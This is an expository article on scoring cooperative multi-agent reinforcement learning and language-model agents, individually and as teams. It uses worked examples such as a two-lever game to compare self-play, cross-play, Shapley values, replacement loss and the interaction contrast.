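# Evaluating learned agents as a team and one at a time: what each kind of score shows about coordination

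## Policies, teams and the two ways of scoring them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error to act together toward one goal. Each program, called an agent, receives some information about its surroundings, chooses an action, and changes its behaviour over many attempts according to the reward that follows. Common test tasks include simulated warehouses, where robots carry shelves through shared aisles, and Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and must rely on hints from the others. Agents built on language models now attempt the same kind of task, though they usually work from a written description of it, without the long training.

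Evaluators can score such agents in two ways. An *individual score* measures how well one agent does alone, how well it does beside a fixed or random partner, or how much it contributes to a team. A *joint score* measures how well a set of agents does when they act at the same time. Agents can do very well on one kind of score and very badly on the other, as a game with only two levers shows.

### The model behind both scores

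The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, motivate it with cases such as two robots that push a box together. Talking takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so each must often decide what to do from its own sensors. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, builds the model from nine parts:

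- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of $n$ agents, $\mathbb{S}$ the set of states the world can be in, and $\mathbb{A}_i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$;
- $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ (one action each);
- $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team;
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations;
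- $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, all agents act simultaneously, the state changes, the team receives a reward, and each agent receives its own observation. An *episode* is one run from the starting state to the last step.

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Formally, $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of its own past actions and observations. A *joint policy* is the set of policies, one per member, that act together. The *team return* is the total reward the team collects in an episode, averaged over episodes:

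$$J(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Evaluators estimate $J$ by averaging the results of many episodes. $J$ depends on all the agents' policies together, and in general it cannot be split into one term per agent.

The single reward makes the group a team. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, require only that members have a common goal and no private goals. Their definition leaves out joint commitments and shared beliefs, which they treat as means to be judged by their effect on the team's performance.

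Separate observations make the problem much harder. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, with as few as two agents, deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given return is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This means no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas such algorithms exist for one agent that sees the full state. For most practical tasks, nobody knows the best achievable return, so evaluators mostly compare learned teams with each other.

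### Two levers

Two agents each pull lever A or lever B, at the same moment and without communicating. If they pull the same lever the team earns 1, otherwise 0, and the episode ends. There is one state, one step and nothing to observe, so a policy shrinks to a single number: the probability of pulling A. Write $p$ for the first agent's number and $q$ for the second's. The team return is the chance of a match:

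$$J(p,q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Three policies are enough for what follows: "always A" ($p=1$), "always B" ($p=0$) and "random" ($p=\tfrac12$).

| First agent | Random partner | Partner always A | Partner always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If an evaluator scores each policy with a random partner, then $q=\tfrac12$, the product term in the formula is zero whatever $p$ is, and every policy scores 0.5. Running more test episodes will not separate the policies, since their true scores are equal. The joint score does distinguish them, but only through the product term, which depends on both policies in the pair. A with A earns 1, A with B earns 0, and random with random earns 0.5.

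Using a different test partner would not fix the individual score. With a partner that always pulls A, "always A" scores 1 and "always B" scores 0, but that ranking only reflects which action the partner always takes. Two "always B" agents would each score 0 with that partner but a perfect 1 as a team.

"Always A" and "always B" are each a *convention*, an arbitrary shared habit that works only with partners who have it too. A convention must also exist before play starts. Because the agents act separately, the probability of a joint action, given what each has seen, is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. Two agents that both followed the same coin flip would always match, but the game doesn't give them a shared coin, so training would have to supply one.

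### Training runs and seeds

Teams learn in two main ways. In *decentralised training*, each agent learns separately, using its own experience. In *centralised training for decentralised execution*, training may use any information, including the other agents' policies and the true state of the world, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. Amato describes the second as the most common.

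Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied the two-lever game with a reward of 10 instead of the 1 used above. Their simpler learners ignored the partner. Each kept an estimated value for each of its two actions and, after every pull, moved the estimate for the chosen action a little toward the reward it received. While the partner explores at random, both actions are worth 5 on average, but the estimates fluctuate because individual rewards vary. Once the agents start to favour the action with the higher estimate, a small lead tends to grow, because an agent that chooses A more often makes A more rewarding for its partner, which then chooses A more often too. The pairs coordinated quickly, and over 100 trials they settled on each of the two matching outcomes about half the time. Learners that also tracked the partner's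 behaviour and kept a value for each of the four joint actions did modestly better after a given number of rounds.

A *training run* is one complete training from one random starting point. Researchers often call it a *seed*, after the number that fixes the program's random choices. The same algorithm can produce different policies from different seeds because the starting parameters differ and learning follows noisy estimates of which change would help. If several joint policies are equally good, nothing in the task makes all runs learn the same one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that swerve to avoid collisions. Whether a run's robots learn to swerve left or right is random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time when they meet.

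This divergence is common but not inevitable. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) examines a bonus that many algorithms give an agent for keeping its choices random. It proves that, for an idealised learner with a separate parameter for every history and action, training from any starting point leads to the same joint policy if the bonus is large enough, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. In Hanabi, standard learners with such a bonus scored almost as well with partners from other runs as with their own. Treating interchangeable options alike can also lower scores. In the two-lever game, A and B are interchangeable, so the only policy that treats them alike is "random". All runs would agree on this policy, and every pair would score 0.5.

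Language-model agents fit the same model with one adjustment. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models write a joint policy as a program, and counted each generated program as the analogue of one training run. They also tested models that choose each action directly from a text description. In one of their games, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light as a signal. The second player then guesses the animal, and the team scores +10 if the guess is right and −10 if it is wrong. The first player can instead remove the wall between them, for a guaranteed team score of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat and coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2, as the second player, took "light on" to mean the dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its own reading as the usual or natural one.

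Some newer models still choose to remove the wall. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 5 did so more often at higher reasoning effort.

### Three meanings of "how good are these agents?"

Someone evaluating a group of learned agents may want to know how skilled each member is. An individual score addresses that, and it is useful in many tasks. For example, a warehouse robot that cannot find its way to a shelf will be a poor member of any team. The two-lever game is an extreme case because an agent cannot be skilled at it independently of its partner.

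Someone who wants to know how well a particular team works needs the joint score of the policies that will act together, $J(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$. If those agents trained together, this is their *self-play score*.

A third possible question is whether the training method produces agents that work well with partners they did not train with. Testing a single team for more episodes cannot answer this. The evaluator has to repeat the training and combine agents from different runs, which gives a *cross-play score*. This score can be far lower than the score with training partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports one Hanabi method whose agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

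Three imaginary training methods for the two-lever game show how the answers can vary separately:

| What the method produces | One agent, random partner | Team from one run | Agents from two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pair that both pull A or both pull B, by chance | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| A pair that both pull A, in every run | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A pair that both pull at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

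The individual score is the same in every row. The first and second methods have the same self-play score, and the first and third have the same average cross-play score, 0.5. Under the first method, however, any given pair from two runs either always scores 0 or always scores 1, whereas a pair acting at random sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

Which score matters depends on how the agents will be used. The first method is enough for an operator who trains one pair of lever-pullers and always deploys them together, but not for a company whose vehicles will meet another company's vehicles on the road.

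### Coordination and reward

From here on, *coordination* means that each agent's actions suit what the others do, and would serve the task less well if the others acted differently. For example, pulling A suits a partner who pulls A. A match in one episode may be luck, since two random agents match half the time and have a 1 in 32 chance of matching five times in a row. Evidence of coordination therefore has to come from a pattern over many episodes.

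Coordination and high reward can each occur without the other. If a match on B in the lever game paid only 0.6, two agents who always pulled B would still be perfectly coordinated, and neither could improve the result by switching alone. But they would earn less than a pair who always pulled A. Claus and Boutilier would call that outcome a suboptimal equilibrium.

Reward without coordination is just as easy to construct. Forkel and colleagues use a three-action game in which two of the actions earn 2 if the agents' choices match and lose 2 if they clash. The third earns 1 whatever the partner does, so agents who take it are rewarded without having to fit their actions together. Defining coordination as high reward would make it impossible to ask whether a team's score comes from coordination, and would leave no name for agents whose actions fit together in ways their designers did not want.

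The distinction also matters outside toy games. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a simulated task in which agents choose jobs spread over a map. When several agents clash by picking the same job, the nearest keeps it and the others lose a turn. Teams with nearly identical returns worked together in substantially different ways, and an explicit penalty for clashes changed the agents' behaviour but had little effect on the return. Counting clashes is not enough on its own, because a team can avoid them by doing very little.

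## Scoring an agent by itself or by its contribution

The team return depends on every policy in the team, so an evaluator scoring one agent must first decide what to do with the other places. The evaluator can leave them empty or fill them with a random partner, a scripted partner, or agents that the tested agent has never encountered. Another option is to keep the agent's real teammates and measure how far the return falls without the agent. The same policy can score well under one of these procedures and badly under another.

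### The agent alone or with a fixed partner

The simplest procedure is to run the agent in the task alone and record its return. This works only if one agent can do some of the task. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) uses Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents walk around a grid and collect food. Every agent and food item has a level, and agents can take an item only if the levels of those standing next to it add up to at least the item's level. In the ordinary mode, a solo score shows whether an agent can find and collect the low-level items. In the cooperative mode, every item requires the combined levels of all the agents, so a lone agent scores 0 however well it moves. Language models can often do a whole task alone, so their solo score is also the baseline that a team has to beat.

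If the task needs more than one agent, the evaluator can add a partner whose policy $\rho$ never changes and record $J(\pi_i,\rho)$. In the two-lever game, every policy scores 0.5 with a random partner, so the score can't distinguish between policies. In longer games, a random partner can do harm. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, found that randomly moving agents ran into the map's borders, which costs reward, and stripped apple trees bare, so the trees stopped producing. An agent's score with such a partner partly measures the partner's damage. A scripted partner avoids this damage, but the score then measures how well the agent works with that one script.

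### Unfamiliar partners

Averaging over many partners is the natural next step. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of building agents that can cooperate on the fly with teammates they have not trained with, and with no protocol agreed beforehand. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests language models on the same ability, traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. If $g$ is the distribution from which the evaluator draws teammates, the agent's score is

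$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i}\sim g}\left[J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\right]$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) extends the problem to teams in which the designer controls several members and strangers fill the remaining places, with a random draw deciding who plays.

In a longer lever game, this score can correctly distinguish an adaptable agent from a fixed one. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, a match earns 1 point in each round, and the agents see each other's earlier pulls. Half the partners in the pool always pull A and half always pull B. "Always A" then averages 5 points out of 10. An agent that pulls at random in the first round and afterwards copies its partner's last pull averages 9.5, because it can fail to match only in the first round.

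Two of these adaptable agents make a poor team, though. If they match in the first round, they match in all ten. If they clash, each switches to the lever the other has just pulled, so they clash in every later round too. Their average is 5, the same as a pair that pulls at random throughout. Testing the agents only with partners that never adapt does not reveal this problem.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a large suite of tests with unfamiliar partners, and one of its modes would detect the two copying agents. Each test *scenario* combines a *substrate* with a *background population*. The substrate is the physical part of a game: the map, the objects and the rules. The background population is a set of ready-made agents that the agents under test, called the *focal population*,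 never meet in training. Developers may train on the substrate as much as they like.

Each player has its own reward, so the suite includes competitive and mixed games as well as cooperative ones. The main score is the *focal per-capita return*:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of players, $R_i$ is player $i$'s own total reward, $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and $m$ is the number of focal players. The evaluator draws each player's policy independently from that player's population.

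In *resident* mode the focal agents are the majority, and in *visitor* mode they are the minority. Visitor scenarios often test whether a newcomer can notice and follow the local conventions. In *universalization* mode there is no background population, and every agent runs the same policy. The copying agents would fail in this mode.

Because the draws are independent, a test episode may contain two cooks even if training produced one cook and one waiter. The protocol is designed to penalise this kind of fixed division of labour, so the focal return is a poor guide to how well a team will perform if its members always work together in the same roles. It does reveal failures that don't appear in training scores. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the collective reward often coped less well with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

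The focal return also leaves out what happens to the background players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) explains that the total return over all players would not work as a general score, because it is always zero in a purely competitive game. The paper suggests reporting the background players' return as a second measure, to show whether the focal agents gain at others' expense.

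A public contest in 2023 showed another weakness. Twenty-three teams took part, and in the final phase the organisers ran each entry on 51 scenarios that the entrants had not seen. The winner had written its policy by hand for the particular substrates. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked whether high scores came from social ability. The organisers had labelled each scenario with its social demands, such as following a convention or returning a favour. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands and modelled an entry's expected score as a product of seven factors, one for each demand. If a scenario includes the demand, the factor is the entry's ability to meet it. Every absent demand gets the same base rate, which reflects how well the entry does when nothing social is required.

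The higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base rates, while some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for following conventions and for reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. The evidence is only suggestive, because some demands appear in few scenarios, several always occur together, and the model predicted some entries' scores too poorly for their profiles to be used. Still, a good average score with unfamiliar agents can come from general competence, so an evaluator needs to know which scenarios produced it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that applies the same approach to language-model agents.

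### Taking the agent out of its own team

All the scores so far remove an agent from its teammates. *Difference evaluation* keeps the teammates and removes the agent. If $\rho$ is the policy that takes its place, the *replacement loss* is

$$L_i = J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - J(\rho,\pi_{-i})$$

Researchers first used the same subtraction as a training signal, one step at a time. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) gives the usual form, in which a default action $c_i$ replaces the agent's own action $a_i$ and the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stay as they were:

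$$D_i = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - R(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},c_i))$$

The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so any change in the agent's action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount. $D_i$ also leaves out much of the reward that teammates would have earned anyway.

Difference evaluation undervalues members who can cover for each other. If two fire crews wet the same patch of ground, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the team needs one of them. It also undervalues agents when there are too few of them. If a job needs three agents and only two have turned up, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets credit for being in the right place.

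### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, deals with overlap by looking at smaller teams too. Let $v(S)$ be the return when the members in the set $S$ play and stand-ins fill the other places. Imagine the members joining one by one, and record how much the return rises when agent $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders of joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

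Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ members. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the values always add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the full team's gain over a team of only stand-ins, whereas replacement losses may not.

For two agents the formula is just an average of two numbers, the gain from joining first and the gain from joining second:

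$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

### Two teams with the same Shapley values

If both trained agents in a lever team always pull A, and a random agent replaces any absent member, the team earns 1 when both trained agents play and 0.5 otherwise.

For comparison, the two agents in an *additive team* have separate jobs. Each has its own pair of levers, one of which adds 0.5 to the team's reward whatever the other agent does. A trained agent always pulls that lever, while a random agent pulls it half the time and so adds 0.25 on average. The team's average reward is therefore 0.5 with two random agents, 0.75 with one trained agent and one random agent, and 1 with two trained agents.

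| | Lever team | Additive team |
|---|---|---|
| Both places random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One trained agent | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both trained | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from joining first | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gain from joining second | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value, each agent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Replacement loss, each agent | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sum of the replacement losses | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are identical. In the lever team the whole gain comes from matching, and neither agent is worth anything without the other. In the additive team none of it does. The Shapley value divides the team's gain fairly, but by averaging the two joining gains it discards the difference between them, which is exactly what sets the teams apart. (The interaction contrast, the team's gain minus the gains each member brings when paired with a baseline partner, keeps that difference.)

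The replacement losses do differ. In the lever team, replacing either agent lowers the return by 0.5, which is the team's entire gain, so the two losses add up to twice that gain. But one agent's loss isn't enough to identify the kind of team, because an additive team that starts from 0 and earns 0.5 per trained member would also lose 0.5 when any one member is replaced. An evaluator also needs the all-random team's return to see whether the losses add up to more than the gain.

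Overlapping skills produce the reverse pattern. If either trained agent could raise the return from 0.5 to 1 on its own, both replacement losses would be 0, and both Shapley values would again be 0.25.

### Finding weak and idle members

Contribution scores are good at showing which member of a team is not helping. Heuillet and colleagues trained six agents on Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples without exhausting the trees. Five had roughly equal Shapley values, and the sixth had a value near zero. Recordings showed it wandering without picking anything. When the researchers removed it from the game, the team's reward stayed at about 450. The team's reward alone would not have shown that one of the six was idle.

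In a second game, three predators with speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0 chased a prey, and their Shapley values ranked in the same order as their speeds.

Heuillet and colleagues estimated these values by sampling. For each agent, they drew a random subset of teammates, ran one episode with the agent and one without it, and averaged the difference over $M$ such pairs. With $M=1{,}000$ and three equally fast predators, the estimates came within 5% of the exact values on average. The method needs $2Mn$ episodes for $n$ agents, which is 10,000 for five agents at the same $M$, and took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

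Mahjoub and colleagues wanted a measure cheap enough to track throughout training. Their *Agent Importance* is a difference reward averaged over the $T$ steps of an evaluation:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right)$$

At every step, the researchers copied the simulator once for each agent. The real joint action gives the reward $r^t$, and the copy in which agent $i$ does nothing gives $r^t_{-i}$. They tested five training algorithms, with ten training runs each, on seven foraging tasks and three tasks in a simulated warehouse. Both environments record each agent's own reward, which they hid from the agents and used as a reference.

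Agent Importance correlated strongly with both the Shapley values and the hidden individual rewards, although the Shapley values ranked the agents a little more consistently. When the agents had fixed levels of 1, 2 and 3, Agent Importance ranked them in the right order. These tasks suit it, however, because their team reward comes from individual rewards, which the lever game doesn't have.

Agent Importance takes far less computation than exact Shapley values. With $n$ agents, it needs $n+1$ simulated steps for each real one, while exact Shapley values need the return of every possible subset of agents, which means 16 subsets for four agents and about a million for 20. Mahjoub and colleagues timed both methods on teams of 2 to 50 agents. With 20 agents, the Shapley calculation took about two hours for a single step of the game.

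Mahjoub and colleagues also used the measure to investigate why MAPPO, an algorithm that limits how far the policies move in each update, did worse than the simpler MAA2C in foraging. MAPPO usually does better, as it did in the warehouse, where its average normalised return was 0.83 and MAA2C's was 0.41. In foraging, MAPPO's was 0.85 and MAA2C's was 0.95. On one foraging task, importance was spread more evenly among the MAA2C agents than among the MAPPO agents, which the researchers interpreted as a higher degree of cooperation.

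The two-team example gives a reason to doubt that reading, because contributions are equal in both the lever team and the additive team, but only the lever team coordinates. Equal contributions are not always desirable either. In a combat game that Mahjoub and colleagues also studied, the best strategy requires some soldiers to die early, after which they contribute nothing. Unequal contributions are a good reason to look at what the low scorers are doing, and in Harvest this led to the idle agent.

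A step-by-step measure can also miss help that benefits the team only later. A warehouse robot that clears an aisle gets no reward until another robot delivers a shelf. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) trains a second set of policies to decide which agents to mask at each step, so that an agent's importance can reflect joint and delayed effects.

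### Credit during training

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tests whether difference rewards help agents learn. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire that spreads at random over a grid. The simulator can replay any moment with the same random events. For each agent, it replays one step without that agent's firefighting, and the extra burning is the agent's credit.

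Moghaddasi trained teams from eight seeds with each kind of reward and measured how much of the map burned. The burn score was 26.6% with a single reward shared by the whole team, 24.7% with a simple reward for treating ground on or next to the fire, and 20.9% with difference rewards. For every seed, the team trained with difference rewards had a lower burn score than the teams trained with either alternative.

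Using the same random events in both versions of a step makes the credit much less noisy. When Moghaddasi let the fire spread independently in each version, the variance of the credit rose 934-fold, and almost half the values were negative, even though firefighting can never increase the burning in this simulator.

Few simulators can rewind like this, so many methods train a *critic*, a network that predicts the team's return, and calculate credit from its predictions. An agent's credit is the predicted return for the action it took minus the average prediction over all its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to choose each one. Teams trained this way scored 27.0%, no better than teams trained with the shared reward. Four of these critics explained over 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they gave was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replaying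 to the end of the episode. They also ranked the 20 possible actions in almost the same order for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft.

This is probably because a critic receives only the result of the action each agent took. Fitting those results well does not determine the value of the other 19 actions. Replay also had limits. Even with 256 replays per action, which Moghaddasi ran for one critic, the results were too noisy to identify an agent's best action.

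Work on language-model teams uses the same measures, sometimes loosely. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) starts from the Shapley formula, finds the full calculation intractable, and instead credits each agent with how much the result falls when only that agent is masked. This is a replacement loss, and it would give each agent in the lever team 0.5, where the Shapley value is 0.25. The substitution may not harm training. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared ways of dividing a team's reward on medical cases, and Shapley-style credit did worse than difference rewards.

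*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) checks a new attribution method against true Shapley values in a medical workflow whose three agents solve separate subproblems. This workflow resembles the additive team, so a match with the true values would be little evidence that the method is accurate for teams whose members depend on each other.

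### The stand-in changes the answer

Every contribution score compares the agent with whatever replaces it. The lever team, whose trained members both pull A, shows how much this matters:

| Stand-in for an absent member | Both absent | One absent | None absent | Replacement loss | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

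The trained agents are the same in every row, but the replacement loss takes both its lowest and highest possible values, depending on the stand-in. With "always B" as the stand-in, replacing one agent makes the trained team fail, so each agent is indispensable by that measure. But the trained pair does no better than two stand-ins, which match each other on B, so comparing the pairs gives each agent no credit.

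Heuillet and colleagues also found in practice that scores depend heavily on what replaces the absent agent's actions. In Harvest, they had the agent do nothing, act at random, or borrow the action of a randomly chosen teammate. Shapley values computed with idle and borrowed actions differed by 73.1 reward units on average, in a game where the whole team earned about 450. Those computed with random and borrowed actions differed by only 20.5. Heuillet and colleagues preferred the idle agent because it does not ruin the game for the others. Mahjoub and colleagues also use an idle agent, but point out that it still takes up space and appears in its teammates' observations, and that some simulators have no "do nothing" action. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead picks the default action from the agent's own past experience.

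How an agent's action is cancelled sometimes makes no difference to the agent's credit. In 256 sampled cases, Moghaddasi calculated exactly the same credit whether the replay cancelled the agent's firefighting alone, also made it stand still, or let it move as before. But each replay lasted only one step, so it could not show how the agent's new position would affect later steps in the episode.

With language-model agents, the evaluator must also decide how much of the agent to remove. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) studies a system in which models of different sizes bid for tasks and also sit on the jury that judges the bids. To calculate Shapley values, the researchers removed a model from every role at once. In the version without a shared memory, the largest model had the highest value throughout, even in settings where another model won more of the tasks, because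 the values included its jury work, which removing it only from the bidding would have left out.

The right stand-in for an agent depends on the decision the score has to inform. To find out whether five robots could do the work of six, an operator should remove one entirely, as Heuillet and colleagues did with their idle apple-picker. If the operator is considering replacing a robot with a different model, the test should use that model in its place.

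## Testing whether a team earns more than its members' separate skill

Two skilled agents can earn a high joint score while ignoring each other. The additive team, whose members have separate jobs, earns 1, the same as two agents that match on A in the lever game. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can compare what a team earns with what it would earn if its members' skills simply added up.

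### The interaction contrast

The calculation needs a baseline agent $r$, for example one that acts at random, and the joint scores of four pairs. Two baseline agents earn $J(r,r)$. Replacing one of them with the trained agent $a$ raises the return by $J(a,r)-J(r,r)$, and replacing the other with the trained agent $b$ raises it by $J(r,b)-J(r,r)$. If neither gain depended on the partner, the trained pair would earn the baseline score plus both gains, which simplifies to

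$$J(a,r)+J(r,b)-J(r,r)$$

The *interaction contrast* is the pair's actual return minus this prediction:

$$I(a,b)=J(a,b)-J(a,r)-J(r,b)+J(r,r)$$

Epidemiologists use the same quantity under the same name. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calculates it from the disease risk of people with both, only one, or neither of two risk factors. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* applies the formula to the response rates of the four patient groups in trials that test two treatments at once.

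The terms can also be grouped as $[J(a,b)-J(r,b)]-[J(a,r)-J(r,r)]$. This is the gain from replacing the baseline agent $r$ with $a$ when the partner is $b$, minus the gain from the same replacement when the partner is another baseline agent. The Shapley value averages these two gains, so it doesn't show the difference between them.

With a random agent as the baseline, the examples so far give:

| Pair | $J(a,b)$ | $J(a,r)$ | $J(r,b)$ | $J(r,r)$ | Contrast |
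|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A with always A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always A with always B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Additive team | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

The matching and clashing pairs differ only in what they earn together, and the contrast detects this difference. The additive team's contrast is zero because each member adds the same gain with any partner.

The contrast depends on the choice of baseline agent as much as contribution scores depend on the choice of stand-in. If the baseline agent pulls A with probability $r$, the contrast in the lever game is $2(p-r)(q-r)$. Two agents that always pull A therefore have a contrast of +0.5 against a random baseline, 0 against a baseline that always pulls A, and +2 against one that always pulls B. The +2 is larger than any score the team can earn because the contrast combines four scores, so the contrast is not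 the share of the return that comes from coordination.

### Two hunters who ignore each other

A contrast of zero means that the members' gains add up. But the gains of agents that ignore each other don't always add up. Suppose two hunters look for the same animal. A trained hunter catches it with probability 0.6 and a random hunter with probability 0.2, whatever the other hunter does. The team succeeds if either hunter does, so it fails only if both fail:

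- two trained hunters succeed with probability $1-0.4\times0.4=0.84$;
- one trained and one random hunter succeed with probability $1-0.4\times0.8=0.68$;
- two random hunters succeed with probability $1-0.8\times0.8=0.36$.

The contrast is $0.84-0.68-0.68+0.36=-0.16$. It is negative even though the agents never interfered with each other, because in some hunts both would have caught the animal, and a second catch adds nothing.

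The opposite error can occur when a task needs both workers to succeed. Suppose one must build a part and the other must deliver it, and each succeeds with the same probabilities as before. The trained pair then scores 0.36, the mixed pairs 0.12 each and the random pair 0.04. The contrast is +0.16, although neither worker adapts to the other.

More generally, let $a$, $b$ and $r$ be the success probabilities of the two trained agents and the baseline. The contrast is $-(a-r)(b-r)$ if the team needs only one agent to succeed and $+(a-r)(b-r)$ if it needs both. Its magnitude therefore grows as the agents become more skilled, even if they never coordinate.

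Both effects disappear on a logarithmic scale. If either hunter is enough, the team fails only when both fail, so their failure probabilities multiply and the logarithms add. The four failure probabilities are 0.16, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.64. Since $0.16\times0.64=0.32\times0.32$, the contrast of their logarithms is 0. If the team needs both workers, their success probabilities multiply instead, and the contrast is 0 on the logarithm of success.

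| Scale (higher is better) | Either success is enough | Both successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | −0.16 | +0.16 |
| Minus the logarithm of the failure probability | 0 | +0.23 |
| Logarithm of the success probability | −0.42 | 0 |

Medical researchers have long known this problem. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction on three scales: differences in response rates, ratios of response rates, and ratios of odds. On both ratio scales, where 1 means no interaction, the two hunters score about 0.65. All three scales therefore give a negative interaction, even though the hunters never affect each other. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. When both agents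 are useful, an interaction on at least one scale is therefore guaranteed.

### When the sign can be trusted

Some contrasts keep their sign under every rescaling that gives higher scores higher values, so no such rescaling can make those teams look additive. Let $f$ be any such rescaling of the scores in the lever game. Two agents that always pull A have a contrast of $f(1)-f(0.5)-f(0.5)+f(0.5)=f(1)-f(0.5)$, which is positive. An agent that always pulls A, paired with one that always pulls B, has a contrast of $f(0)-f(0.5)$, which is negative.

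The hunters' contrast, however, depends on the scale, because their mixed pairs score 0.68, between the random pair's 0.36 and the trained pair's 0.84. Stretching the scale above 0.68 makes the contrast more positive, and stretching it below 0.68 makes it more negative. Scores usually fall in this order in practice, so the contrast usually depends on the scale.

A positive contrast stays positive under every rescaling of the scores if the trained pair scores higher than both mixed pairs and at least one mixed pair scores no higher than two baseline agents. An evaluator can check this from the four scores, given enough test episodes to estimate them well.

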